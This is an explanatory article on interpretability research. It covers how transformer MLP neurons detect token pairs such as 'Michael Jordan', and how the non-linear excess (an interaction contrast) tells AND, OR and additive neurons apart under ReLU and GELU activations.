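# How MLP neurons in transformers detect pairs of tokens, and how non-linear tests measure it

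## How do two adjacent tokens reach the same neuron?

Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and meaning often depends on several consecutive tokens together. "Michael" is a common first name and "Jordan" can be a surname, a country or a river, but "Michael" followed by "Jordan" usually refers to the basketball player. To correctly complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model has to combine the two tokens somewhere between input and output.

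Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into steps a person can follow. They have looked for this combining step largely in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They study token pairs, each made up of the current token and the one just before it. A single MLP neuron might respond to a pair as a logical AND (both tokens must be present) or as an OR (either is enough). It might also compute only a weighted sum, in which each token adds its own amount regardless of the other.

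### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000. Common words get their own token, and rarer words are split into several. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which splits into "Liber" and "tarian". The model stores a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary. This vector is called the token's embedding. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model that interpretability researchers often use, each vector has 2,560 entries and passes through 32 layers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). Researchers usually number layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.

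A transformer keeps a running total at each position in the text, starting with the token's embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Every layer computes its output from the stream and adds it back in. Each position has its own stream, so "Michael" and "Jordan" begin as separate vectors, and neither depends on the other token.

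Information can move from one token's stream to another only through attention, as *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. An attention head working at "Jordan" compares a query vector from that position with a key vector from each position up to and including it, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then applies a linear transformation to the vector at each position, averages the results using the weights, and adds the average to the stream at "Jordan". A head that puts most of its weight on the position just before is called a previous-token head. Elhage and colleagues found one in the first layer of a two-layer model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports another in the model it studies, though several heads in the same layer jointly perform this function.

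MLP layers, by contrast, treat each position on its own. One neuron in such a layer computes

output = activation(w·x + b)

where x is the residual stream at that position, w is the neuron's list of input weights and b is a constant, the bias. The expression w·x means multiplying each entry of x by the matching weight and adding everything up. The number inside the brackets is the pre-activation. The activation function then bends it: ReLU, the simplest, turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone, and GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. (Some newer models use a gated variant, which multiplies the result by a second weighted sum.) Finally the neuron's output scales a second vector, its output weights, and the layer adds that vector to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, which comes to about 10,000 in Pythia 2.8B.

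### Following "Michael Jordan"

Consider a neuron at the position of "Jordan". The stream there starts as the embedding E(Jordan), with no trace of "Michael". A previous-token head now places a weight a on the position before, multiplies E(Michael) by the head's fixed matrix M, and adds the product to the stream. The neuron's pre-activation becomes

w·E(Jordan) + a × w·M E(Michael) + b

One term depends on the current token and the other on the previous token. Elhage and colleagues derive the general form for a one-layer transformer, with one term for the current token and one for each head and the tokens it attends to. An input like this, with a term for each token but none for the pair, is called an additive input. The sum preserves word order because M maps the previous token's vector to different directions from those of the current token's embedding. "Duncan" therefore adds a different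 vector to a later layer's input when it is a first name than when it is a surname.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how literally the sum holds in Pythia 2.8B, in a series of posts on how the model recalls which sport an athlete plays. For names of exactly two tokens, the team replaced the first two layers with a plain sum. The surname contributed its embedding plus the output of the first MLP layer. The first name contributed its own embedding and first-layer MLP output, both transformed by a fixed linear map through the attention heads of layers 0 and 1. The marker at the start of the text contributed a constant. To get this sum, the team replaced the output of the second MLP layer with its average, which lowered accuracy on the sport from 85% to 81% when the answer was read off after layer 6. They also froze each head's attention weights at their average values, which lowered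 accuracy only slightly further. The result covers one model, and only athletes whose sport the model already predicted with more than 50% probability.

The sum is only approximate for two reasons. First, the attention weight a comes from a comparison between the two tokens, so it can depend on the pair. Kamoda and colleagues found a first-layer head in GPT-2 for which "Jackson" has its strongest affinities with "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Second, layer normalisation divides the stream by its own standard deviation before each layer uses it. This divisor depends on both tokens, although it rescales the two terms by the same factor.

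A measurement in a different model suggests that the first effect is usually modest and that what attention adds depends mostly on the preceding token. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, recorded the layer 1 attention output at the second token of two-token words in Llama 2-7B. When they kept the first token and changed the second, the outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. For words with different first tokens, the average was 0.74.

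### Why a sum is not enough

Write u(Michael) for everything the first name contributes to the input and v(Jordan) for everything the surname contributes. Let f be any linear function of the input, that is, any weighted sum of its entries. Then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan)
= f(u(Michael)) + f(v(Jordan)) + f(u(Tim)) + f(v(Duncan))
= f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

because swapping the surnames only rearranges the same four pieces. A constant added to every input changes nothing, since it appears twice on each side. Google DeepMind uses this identity in the third post of the series to test whether a layer preserves the linear structure of its input.

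Suppose f is meant to score 1 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, who both played basketball, and 0 for the invented Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The real names' scores would add up to 2 and the invented names' to 0, but the two sums must be equal, so no choice of weights will work. f cannot store even a single pairing, because a score of 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for the other three would make the sums 1 and 0. A cut-off can separate Michael Jordan from the other three, since he can have the highest score, but it cannot separate both real names from the invented ones. If both real names score above the cut-off, their scores add up to more than twice the cut-off. The invented names' scores have the same sum, so at least one of them must also exceed the cut-off.

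Elhage and colleagues frequently saw a closely related kind of error in trained one-layer models. Some attention heads in these models raise the probability of a next word given the current word and an earlier one. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. This happens because the head stores the link between "keep" and the current word separately from the link between "keep" and the next word, so it cannot record which current word goes with which next word.

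The sum still carries useful information. A rare surname can identify a sport by itself, and the DeepMind team notes that the embedding of an athlete's last token often contains some hint of the sport before any layer has run. But a fact specific to one pair of tokens needs a term for that pair, which only a non-linear step can create. In an MLP layer, that step is the activation function. The non-linear excess, which distinguishes an AND from an OR or a plain sum, measures how far a neuron departs from the four-name identity.

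### The first layer that can see a pair

The first layer where a pair term can appear depends on how attention and the MLP are connected. In GPT-2, each layer runs attention first and passes the updated residual stream to the MLP. If x is the stream entering the layer, the MLP receives x + attention(x), so even the first MLP can have information about both tokens in its input.

Pythia models run the two side by side. Both receive x, and the layer adds both outputs at the end:

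new x = x + attention(x) + MLP(x)

Biderman and colleagues chose this arrangement for every Pythia model because it makes training more efficient. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that GPT-J uses the same design. As Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark explain in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), the first MLP layer then depends only on the current token. According to the DeepMind team, replacing that layer in Pythia with a second embedding table, with one entry per token, would not change the model's outputs. A search for pair detectors in Pythia therefore has to start at the second layer (layer 1).

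A layer that can combine two tokens does not necessarily do so. Llama 2-7B runs attention before the MLP, so its layer 0 could combine them, but Busigin and Pinter found that for words split into two tokens, the important information from the first token reaches the second position only at layer 1. Across twelve models, they also found that the transfer finishes sooner when attention has direct access to the distance between tokens. The first token's stream stops being essential by layer 1 or 2 in models with rotary position encoding, which supplies that distance, but remains essential through layers 5 to 8 in models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position.

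### Detokenization, lookup and superposition

Detokenization is the conversion of several tokens into one internal representation of the word or name they spell. The term goes back to *Softmax Linear Units*, in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained language models with an altered activation function to try to make the neurons easier to interpret. In the early layers they found many neurons that respond to multi-token words, including one that fires on "ing" when it completes "Trend|ing". Lad and colleagues later proposed detokenization as the first of four stages a model goes through to make a prediction. They point out that early attention heads concentrate on nearby tokens, as this stage would require, but they present the stages as a hypothesis and describe the boundaries between them as fuzzy.

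Lookup maps a recognised token sequence to stored information about it, such as "Michael Jordan" to basketball. One neuron could in principle both detect the name with its input weights and add the fact to the residual stream with its output weights. The athlete experiments test whether models do this in one step or several.

There are far too many token pairs for each to have its own neuron. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, while Pythia 2.8B has roughly 330,000 MLP neurons across all its layers. Only a small share of those pairs spell a word or a name, but even these far outnumber the neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons and using each neuron for several features. Features that share neurons can interfere with each other, but the interference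 stays tolerable as long as most features are rare, because they seldom occur together.

### Research tools

A linear probe is a classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether a weighted sum of their entries predicts some property. The DeepMind team trained probes to predict an athlete's sport, using 80% of its athletes' names, and tested them on the remaining 20%. A successful probe shows that the information is present in linear form, but not that the model uses it. Since no linear function can store a pairing, if a probe does badly on the summed input but well a few layers later, this suggests that the layers in between perform a non-linear computation.

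ROC AUC (also AUROC) measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a random member of the first group scores higher than a random member of the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Kamoda and colleagues used it to measure how well each first-layer head in GPT-2 picks out earlier tokens that form a genuine two-token sequence with the current one. The best head averaged 0.88.

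Mean ablation replaces the output of a neuron, head or layer with its average over many inputs. The component goes on contributing its usual constant but no longer reacts to the particular text, and the drop in performance indicates how much that reaction mattered. (Zero ablation sets the output to zero instead, which also removes the constant and can do more damage.)

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a source text and a target text, then make a third forward pass on the target with one internal vector copied from the source (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). For example, Busigin and Pinter used the words "poor" and "error", split as "po|or" and "err|or". They copied the layer 1 attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and near the end of the network the vector at that position resembled the one for "poor" instead of "error".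 A finer version, path patching, changes only what one chosen component passes to another.

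## How can one number tell an AND from an OR or a plain sum?

To find out how a neuron treats a pair such as "Michael Jordan", a researcher has to compare its output when both tokens are present with its output when one or both are missing. Google DeepMind's team reduced that comparison to one number, the non-linear excess. It is positive for an AND, negative for an OR and zero for a plain sum.

### Four conditional activations

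Let A stand for "the previous token is Michael" and B for "the current token is Jordan". Every input then falls into one of four cells. The neuron's average output within a cell is a conditional activation:

- E(A and B) is the output on "Michael Jordan".
- E(not A and B) is the average output on other first names followed by "Jordan", such as Keith Jordan.
- E(A and not B) is the average output on "Michael" followed by other surnames, such as Michael Smith.
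- E(not A and not B) is the average output on names that contain neither token. This cell is the baseline.

The baseline is needed because, as Google DeepMind notes, a neuron's average activation is generally far from zero. An output of 3 on "Michael Jordan" means little if the neuron gives 2.9 on every name. The team therefore subtracts the baseline from each of the other three cells. This leaves the effect of the pair, the effect of "Jordan" alone and the effect of "Michael" alone. The excess is the first of these minus the other two:

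[E(A and B) - E(not A and not B)]
- [E(not A and B) - E(not A and not B)]
- [E(A and not B) - E(not A and not B)]

The baseline appears three times, once with a minus sign and twice with a plus sign, so one copy remains:

non-linear excess = E(A and B) - E(not A and B) - E(A and not B) + E(not A and not B)

The excess is also what "Michael" adds in front of "Jordan" minus what it adds in front of other surnames. The first amount is E(A and B) - E(not A and B), and the second is E(A and not B) - E(not A and not B). In a plain sum "Michael" adds the same amount in front of every surname, so the excess is zero. For example, if the baseline is 1, "Michael" adds 2 and "Jordan" adds 3, the cells are 6, 4, 3 and 1, and 6 - 4 - 3 + 1 = 0. This is the four-name identity again, with averages over many names in place of Tim and Duncan.

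An ideal AND outputs 1 for the pair and 0 otherwise, so its excess is 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1. An ideal OR outputs 1 if either token is present, so its excess is 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1. The OR's excess is negative because each token alone already produces the full output, so the pair's output is less than the sum of the two separate effects.

### Different gates with the same score

The calculation does not work in reverse, because several quite different neurons share each score.

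| Behaviour | Michael Jordan | Other first name + Jordan | Michael + other surname | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| NOR (neither token) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| Michael but not Jordan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | -1 |
| XOR (exactly one token) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | -2 |
| Sum | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Jordan only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four cells that can each be on or off allow sixteen patterns. Four of them have an excess of +1, four have -1, six have 0, XOR has -2 and its opposite has +2. The values repeat because swapping "Jordan present" with "Jordan absent" flips the sign of the excess. This swap turns an AND into "Michael but not Jordan", which has an excess of -1. Swapping "Michael present" with "Michael absent" as well produces NOR and brings the excess back to +1. A NOR neuron therefore has the same excess as a perfect detector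 of Michael Jordan, even though it is inactive on that name and active on almost all others.

Real neurons also produce graded outputs. A neuron with conditional activations of 10, 6, 3 and 0 has an excess of 1, the same as the ideal AND, but a plain sum would account for 9 of the 10 it outputs on "Michael Jordan". A report on a neuron should therefore show all four conditional activations next to the excess.

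A positive excess also doesn't show where the AND was computed. Earlier layers may have already computed it, and the neuron may only pass it on, so the athlete experiments compare the excess before and after the activation function.

### The interaction term of a factorial experiment

Google DeepMind's 2023 post credits the idea to forthcoming work by Lovis Heindrich and Lucia Quirke. The paper they published that year, *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, does not contain the formula. It describes neurons in Pythia 70M that continue common German phrases only if an earlier neuron has detected German text. This is a kind of AND, but Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues measured it by ablating the German neuron.

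The arithmetic is standard statistics. In a two-by-two factorial experiment, researchers vary two factors at two levels each and measure the outcome for all four combinations. The interaction is the part of the outcome that the two separate effects do not explain. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, define it for two treatments as p11 - p10 - p01 + p00, where p11 is the response rate of patients who receive both and p00 the rate of those who receive neither. Epidemiologists call this expression the interaction contrast (*Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection*, 2024) and use it to ask whether one risk factor adds more risk when another is present.

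The link to a pair term is easiest to see in a regression. Let A and B equal 1 when the token is present and 0 when it is absent, and write the neuron's average output as

output = c + a×A + b×B + d×A×B

The four cells are then c + a + b + d, c + b, c + a and c. When we substitute these into the formula for the excess, everything cancels except d, the coefficient of the pair term.

Some textbooks report a scaled version of d. Purdue University's *Lecture 12* works through an experiment with average outcomes of 30 with both factors, 33.3 with only the first, 20 with only the second and 26.7 with neither. The four-cell difference d is 3.33. The lecture defines the interaction effect as half of this, 1.67, and a regression that codes the levels as -1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 gives a coefficient of 0.83. Comparing interaction sizes across studies therefore requires knowing which convention each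 study uses.

The lecture also tests whether the interaction could be due to chance, using the variation among the three measurements within each combination, which the four averages don't show. If there were no interaction, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time.

### The lack of a natural unit

Even with a fixed convention, an excess of 2 in one neuron is not necessarily a stronger AND than an excess of 1 in another. If a researcher doubles a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias and halves its output weights, the neuron's activation and excess both double, but the layer still adds the same vector to the residual stream.

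In gated neurons, even the sign of the excess depends on an arbitrary choice. Reversing the signs of such a neuron's second weighted sum and its output weights leaves the layer's output unchanged but turns an excess of +1 into -1. An AND can therefore appear as a neuron that becomes strongly negative on "Michael Jordan" and stays near zero otherwise. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons, point out that the gate and the second sum can each be positive or negative. The four combinations sometimes have quite different functions, so looking only at where a gated neuron is positive is not enough.

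Google DeepMind avoids the unit problem by multiplying each neuron's excess by the neuron's direct effect on a later attention head that reads out the sport. The product measures how much pair-specific signal reaches that head. Both changes described above cancel out of the product because their effect on the output weights reverses their effect on the excess. However, the result covers only one use of the neuron. A neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" perfectly but writes only his birthplace to the stream would score close to zero.

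Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, apply the same four-term difference to the predictions of whole models, GPT-2 and BERT. They run each text with both tokens in place, with either one replaced by a padding token, and with both replaced. Each run gives a vector of predictions, so they take the length of the difference vector and divide it by the length of the original prediction. The result has no unit, but it is never negative, so it cannot distinguish an AND from an OR. In BERT, tokens in the same fixed expression, such as an idiom, interact more strongly than average pairs. In GPT-2 this holds only when the tokens are further apart and further from the predicted word.

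Another option is to report the interaction as a share. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (*Everyone Was Right*, 2026) examine words that can belong to two grammatical classes, such as "walk" as a noun and as a verb. For each word in each class, they average the model's internal vectors. They then split the average into an overall mean, a part for the word, a part for the class and a remainder specific to that combination of word and class. The remainder is the vector counterpart of the excess. Across six models, it makes up about 10% to 25% of the combined squared length of the last three parts at the deepest layer for nouns and verbs. Shares have no unit, but they add up to 100%, so the interaction's share can rise because the word's own part has shrunk. They also depend on which directions the next component reads. Houghton and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement after the final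 linear map that produces the next-token scores, and the interaction's share moved by at most 4.5 percentage points.

Every rescaling so far has been a multiplication, which cannot make a zero interaction nonzero, but a curved rescaling can. Take a trial in which 10% of untreated patients respond, 20% respond to either treatment alone and 40% respond to both. Each treatment doubles the rate, so there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, but on an additive scale the interaction is 0.4 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1. Walter and Belo stress that if both treatments have some effect, having no interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another.

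The additive scale makes sense for a neuron, because later layers receive its output through weighted sums. For a model's predictions, the choice is less clear. Suppose a token's log-odds are -4 with neither input token present, -2 with only one and 0 with both. The effects on the log-odds are a plain sum, but the corresponding probabilities are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and the last is 0.28 higher than a plain sum would give. Singhvi and colleagues convert the models' outputs to probabilities before comparing them, so part of the interaction they measure may come from this conversion.

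### Crossing every first name with every surname

The excess also depends on which inputs go into the averages. Google DeepMind combined every first name with every surname from its athletes, about 100 of each. For a given athlete, this puts one full name in the A-and-B cell, about 100 in each of the two cells with one matching token, and about 10,000 in the baseline.

With this design an additive neuron scores exactly zero. Write u for the neuron's previous-token term and v for its current-token term, and let U be the average of u over all first names except Michael and V the average of v over all surnames except Jordan. Since every first name occurs once with every surname, the cells are

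E(A and B) = u(Michael) + v(Jordan)
E(not A and B) = U + v(Jordan)
E(A and not B) = u(Michael) + V
E(not A and not B) = U + V

and the excess is zero whatever the individual terms are. The crossed design also ties the excess to the remainder that Houghton and colleagues compute. In a table of 100 first names by 100 surnames, subtracting the row average and the column average from a cell and adding back the overall average leaves 0.98 times the excess. In a two-by-two table the factor is a quarter, which explains the smallest of the three numbers in the Purdue example.

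The result still depends on which tokens serve as alternatives. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 whenever the first name is in one set of k names and the surname is in another set of k, and that these sets include Michael and Jordan. A fraction p = (k - 1)/99 of the other first names, and the same fraction of the other surnames, belong to the sets. The four cells average 1, p, p and p², so the excess is (1 - p)². With two names in each set, the excess is 0.98. If Duncan is the other surname in the set, the neuron has the same excess for the invented Michael Duncan as for the real Michael Jordan. With fifty names in each set, the excess drops to 0.26. A neuron that responds to any first name followed by any surname scores zero, since it outputs 1 in all four cells. If the alternatives were padding tokens, as in the experiments of Singhvi and colleagues, the same neuron would be a perfect AND with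 a score of +1.

Crossing also has a drawback, since most of the 10,000 names don't belong to anyone mentioned in the model's training data. A researcher who wants to know how a neuron behaves in ordinary use may prefer to take the four averages from natural text.

### False interactions in natural text

In natural text, some combinations of tokens are more common than others. "in" and "River" come before "Jordan" more often than before most other tokens, because Jordan is also a country and a river. The "not Michael" averages therefore cover a different mix of previous tokens when the current token is "Jordan" than when it isn't, so the cancellation above fails.

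For example, suppose the previous token can be A, X or Y, with terms of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the current token can be B or Z, with terms of 1 and 0. The neuron only adds the two terms. In the text, A occurs before both B and Z, but X occurs only before B and Y only before Z.

| Cell | Tokens that occur | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, B | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| not A and B | X, B | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
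| A and not B | A, Z | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| not A and not B | Y, Z | 0 + 0 = 0 |

The excess is 2 - 1.5 - 1 + 0 = -0.5, so a purely additive neuron looks like an OR. If Y preceded B and X preceded Z instead, the cells would be 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. The excess would then be +0.5, and the same neuron would look like an AND. If X and Y were equally common before B and Z, the excess would be zero again.

For any additive neuron, the false excess is the sum of two differences. The first is the average previous-token term before tokens other than "Jordan" minus its average before "Jordan", excluding cases where the previous token is "Michael". The second is the average current-token term after tokens other than "Michael" minus its average after "Michael", excluding cases where the current token is "Jordan". Collecting more text does not shrink either difference, because both come from which words tend to follow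 which in the language.

Geneticists have studied a close parallel in tests for epistasis, where pairs of genetic variants affect a trait jointly. De los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, simulated traits using real human genotypes from the UK Biobank. One causal site affected the trait additively, and they tested for an interaction between two markers that had no effect of their own. When the markers were uncorrelated, they detected an interaction in about 5% of cases, the rate expected by chance. When the markers were slightly correlated (with an R-squared of about 0.1), the rate rose to as much as 28% with data from 250,000 people. Larger samples made the problem worse because they gave the test more power to detect an interaction that came only from the correlations.

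The false interaction arises when the causal site and both markers are all correlated, but the markers do not fully determine the site. The product of the markers then carries some information about the site that neither marker carries alone. In the token example, the label "not A" acts as an imperfect marker because it does not show whether the previous token was X or Y, which the current token partly reveals.

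The causal site in a genetic study is usually unknown. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* (2025) describes careful adjustment for the known additive effects as the best solution available, with no guarantee that it is enough. Researchers who study a language model can see every token, so they can fit a separate term for each previous token and each current token, subtract the fitted sum and compute the excess from what is left. This works only if the tokens appear in enough different combinations. It would fail in the example above, where X never precedes Z and Y never precedes B. An additive fit could match any four cell averages perfectly there, so it would remove a real AND along with the false OR.

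The effect of such correlations depends on the model and the layer. Nouns and verbs typically follow different words, so part of the interaction that Houghton and colleagues found for "walk" could come from the preceding context. To estimate how much, they trained a linear map to predict the vector at each position from the one before it, using only words outside the test set. At the deepest layer, the preceding context explained 8% to 21% of the interaction across their six models. In the models trained on a small corpus of child-appropriate text, the figure reached 44% a quarter of the way through the layers, while in Pythia it stayed small at every layer. A search for token-pair detectors also begins in the early layers.

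### How large an excess counts?

A model with fixed weights gives the same output every time it reads the same input, so a crossed table of names in one fixed prompt contains no random noise. It also contains no information about how the outputs would change in another prompt. In natural text the surrounding words vary, and each conditional activation has a sampling error. If individual outputs in every cell vary with a standard deviation s, and the cells contain n1, n2, n3 and n4 independent examples, the standard error of the excess is

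s × √(1/n1 + 1/n2 + 1/n3 + 1/n4)

The standard error depends mostly on the cell with the fewest examples, which is nearly always the pair itself. With 25 occurrences of "Michael Jordan", 1,000 examples of each token without the other and a million baseline examples, the standard error is about 0.2s. Another million baseline examples would not noticeably reduce it.

These errors average out to zero in the excess, but not in its square, which is always positive. Any measure that squares the interaction, such as a share of squared length, will therefore be above zero on average even in pure noise. Houghton and colleagues avoid this by splitting the examples for each combination into two halves, estimating the interaction separately in each and multiplying the two estimates. The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average. In a test on artificial vectors with a known interaction,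 the method recovered the right share even when the variation between contexts was fifty times as large as the variation between words and classes.

Searching a whole layer creates a similar bias. Among 10,000 neurons, those with the largest measured excess will include many whose measurement errors happened to be positive. Measuring the top neurons again on texts that were not used to select them gives a fairer estimate.

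An excess can also be real even if the model has learned nothing about the pair. Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which contained only separate effects for word and class. Networks without a non-linear activation function could not represent an interaction, but ReLU networks often did. In the widest ones, the interaction's median share was only 0.6%, but it differed significantly from zero in 45% of runs, against the 5% expected by chance. The bend in the activation function was enough to produce it. An excess for "Michael Jordan" is therefore more informative if the same neuron has a much smaller one for invented pairings of the same names, such as "Michael Duncan".

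## Which of these behaviours can a single neuron produce?

A neuron's excess depends on where the two tokens place it on the curve of its activation function. Take a ReLU neuron that gives a weight of 1 to "Michael" as the previous token and a weight of 1 to "Jordan" as the current one, with a bias of -t:

output = ReLU(A + B - t)

As before, A and B are each 1 or 0. The threshold t is the amount the sum must exceed for the neuron to output anything.

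| Threshold t | Michael Jordan | Only one of the tokens | Neither | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At t = 0 every input falls on the straight part of the ReLU, so the neuron computes a sum. At t = 1 it computes an exact AND, and Google DeepMind gives this as the simplest way to build one. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) uses the same construction in a hand-built network, where two inputs of 1 add up to 2, and a bias of -1 followed by a ReLU leaves 1. The rows for t = 0.5 and t = 1.5 have the same excess, but only the neuron with t = 1.5 outputs zero for a single token.

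The input weights are the same in all five rows, so you can't tell from them alone whether a neuron is linear or conjunctive. The surrounding text can also change the neuron's behaviour, because anything else in the residual stream that shifts the pre-activation acts like a change of bias. For example, if an earlier word adds 1 to the pre-activation regardless of the name, the exact AND becomes the plain sum.

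When the two weights differ, the excess is at most the smaller weight. Suppose "Michael" has a weight of 3 and "Jordan" a weight of 1. With a threshold of 1, the neuron outputs 3 for Michael Jordan, 2 for Michael with any other surname and 0 otherwise. Its excess is 1, the maximum for these weights, even though "Michael" alone accounts for most of the output. With a threshold of 3, the excess is still 1, but the neuron is an exact AND because it activates only for Michael Jordan.

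### Why a ReLU neuron cannot be an OR

None of the thresholds in the table gives a negative excess. It follows from the definitions alone that the excess is never negative for a ReLU neuron with an additive input if both tokens move that input in the same direction.

Let z be the neuron's pre-activation for a name with neither token, such as Keith Smith. Replacing "Keith" with "Michael" changes it by p, and replacing "Smith" with "Jordan" changes it by q. Since the input is additive, making both replacements changes it by p + q. For an activation function f, the excess over these four names is

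[f(z + q + p) - f(z + q)] - [f(z + p) - f(z)]

Each bracket is the effect of the same step p, starting from z + q in the first bracket and from z in the second. ReLU is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as its input increases. The slope is 0 below zero and 1 above. This gives three cases.

- If p and q are both positive, the first step starts further right and gains at least as much as the second. The excess is zero or positive, as in an AND.
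- If both are negative, each step is a drop. The first starts further left, where the slope is no steeper, so it loses no more than the second. The excess is again zero or positive, as in a NOR.
- If p and q have opposite signs, the same comparison gives an excess of zero or less, as in "Michael but not Jordan".

In a table that crosses every first name with every surname, the excess is the average of this expression over all the alternatives to "Michael" and "Jordan". The result therefore carries over if "Michael" raises the pre-activation more than every other first name does, and "Jordan" more than every other surname. It is not enough for each name to be above average. Suppose the first names contribute 1 (Michael), 2 (Tim) and -2 (Keith), the surnames contribute 1 (Jordan) and 0 (Smith), and the bias is -2. The neuron then outputs 1 for Tim Jordan and 0 for the other five names. Its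 excess for Michael Jordan is 0 - 0.5 - 0 + 0 = -0.5. This looks like half an OR, but the excess is negative only because the neuron detects a different pair, Tim Jordan.

There is a shorter argument for exact gates. A ReLU outputs 1 only if its pre-activation is exactly 1. With an additive input, the pre-activations for Michael Jordan and Keith Smith have the same total as those for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan, so if three of the four equal 1, the fourth must as well. A ReLU neuron therefore cannot be on in exactly three cells, which rules out OR. XOR is also impossible, because the pre-activations for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan would total 2, while those for the other two names would total at most 0. A ReLU neuron can produce ten of the sixteen on-or-off patterns: the four that are on in a single cell and the six with an excess of zero. Several ReLU neurons together can produce the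 rest. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) presents an algorithm that turns circuits of AND, OR and XOR gates into ReLU networks, in which neurons or small subnetworks reproduce the gates exactly.

The neuron with t = 0 responds to either token, and its output on the pair is twice its output on one token. An OR's output would be the same in both cases. A researcher who checked only whether the neuron was active would miss this difference and might call it an OR.

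A layer can still write an OR to the residual stream with one neuron. ReLU(1 - A - B) is a NOR, and the layer can use negative output weights and a bias to subtract it from 1. The result is 0 when neither token is present and 1 in the other three cases. The proof therefore restricts the neuron's activation, but the output weights can give its effect on later layers either sign.

The argument covers every convex activation function, though the size of the excess varies. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an open language model that squares the output of the ReLU. With t = 0, the outputs become 4, 1, 1 and 0, so the excess is 2. The exact AND at t = 1 has an excess of only 1, even though it is more selective. The model's linear layers have no bias, so any threshold has to come from the rest of the input.

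### GELU

The neurons in Pythia use GELU, which multiplies the pre-activation z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) explains that GELU approaches ReLU far from zero but is neither convex nor always increasing. It falls to its minimum of about -0.17 near z = -0.75, then rises.

Google DeepMind regards GELU as a "soft ReLU" that can implement an AND reasonably well. How well it does so depends on the size of the weights. GELU(A + B - 1) gives 0.84 for the pair, 0 for one token and -0.16 for neither, so its excess is 0.68, compared with 1 for ReLU. If we multiply the weights and the bias by 5, the output is 5 for the pair and almost exactly 0 otherwise. With small weights, GELU also produces an excess where ReLU would simply add the inputs. GELU(A + B) has an excess of 0.27, while ReLU(A + B) has none.

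The convexity argument fails where GELU is concave, which is where its second derivative, a measure of how the curve bends, is negative. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) gives the second derivative as g(z)(√2 - z)(√2 + z), where g is the bell curve of the normal distribution. It is positive between -√2 and √2 (about 1.41) and negative outside that range. The concavity is weak, because the second derivative never falls below -0.11, while it reaches 0.80 at zero.

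Two tokens that each excite the neuron can therefore produce a negative excess if all four pre-activations lie in a concave region of the activation function. For example, if the pre-activation is 1.5 with neither token, 2.5 with either one alone and 3.5 with both, the outputs are 1.40, 2.48, 2.48 and 3.50. The excess is then about -0.07, whereas a ReLU would give exactly zero.

The lowest possible excess is about -0.17, the depth of the dip in GELU. A neuron comes close to it with pre-activations of 0.75 for neither token, 3.75 for either one alone and 6.75 for both, but its output on the pair is then 6.75, so it is almost a plain sum. It also comes close with -6.75, -3.75 and -0.75 in the same cases. Its output is then nearly zero except on the pair, where it is -0.17, so the neuron is a weak AND with its sign reversed. Neither neuron resembles an OR. If both tokens excite a GELU neuron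 more than all the alternatives do and its excess is still strongly negative, its input must already contain a pair term.

### Layer normalisation

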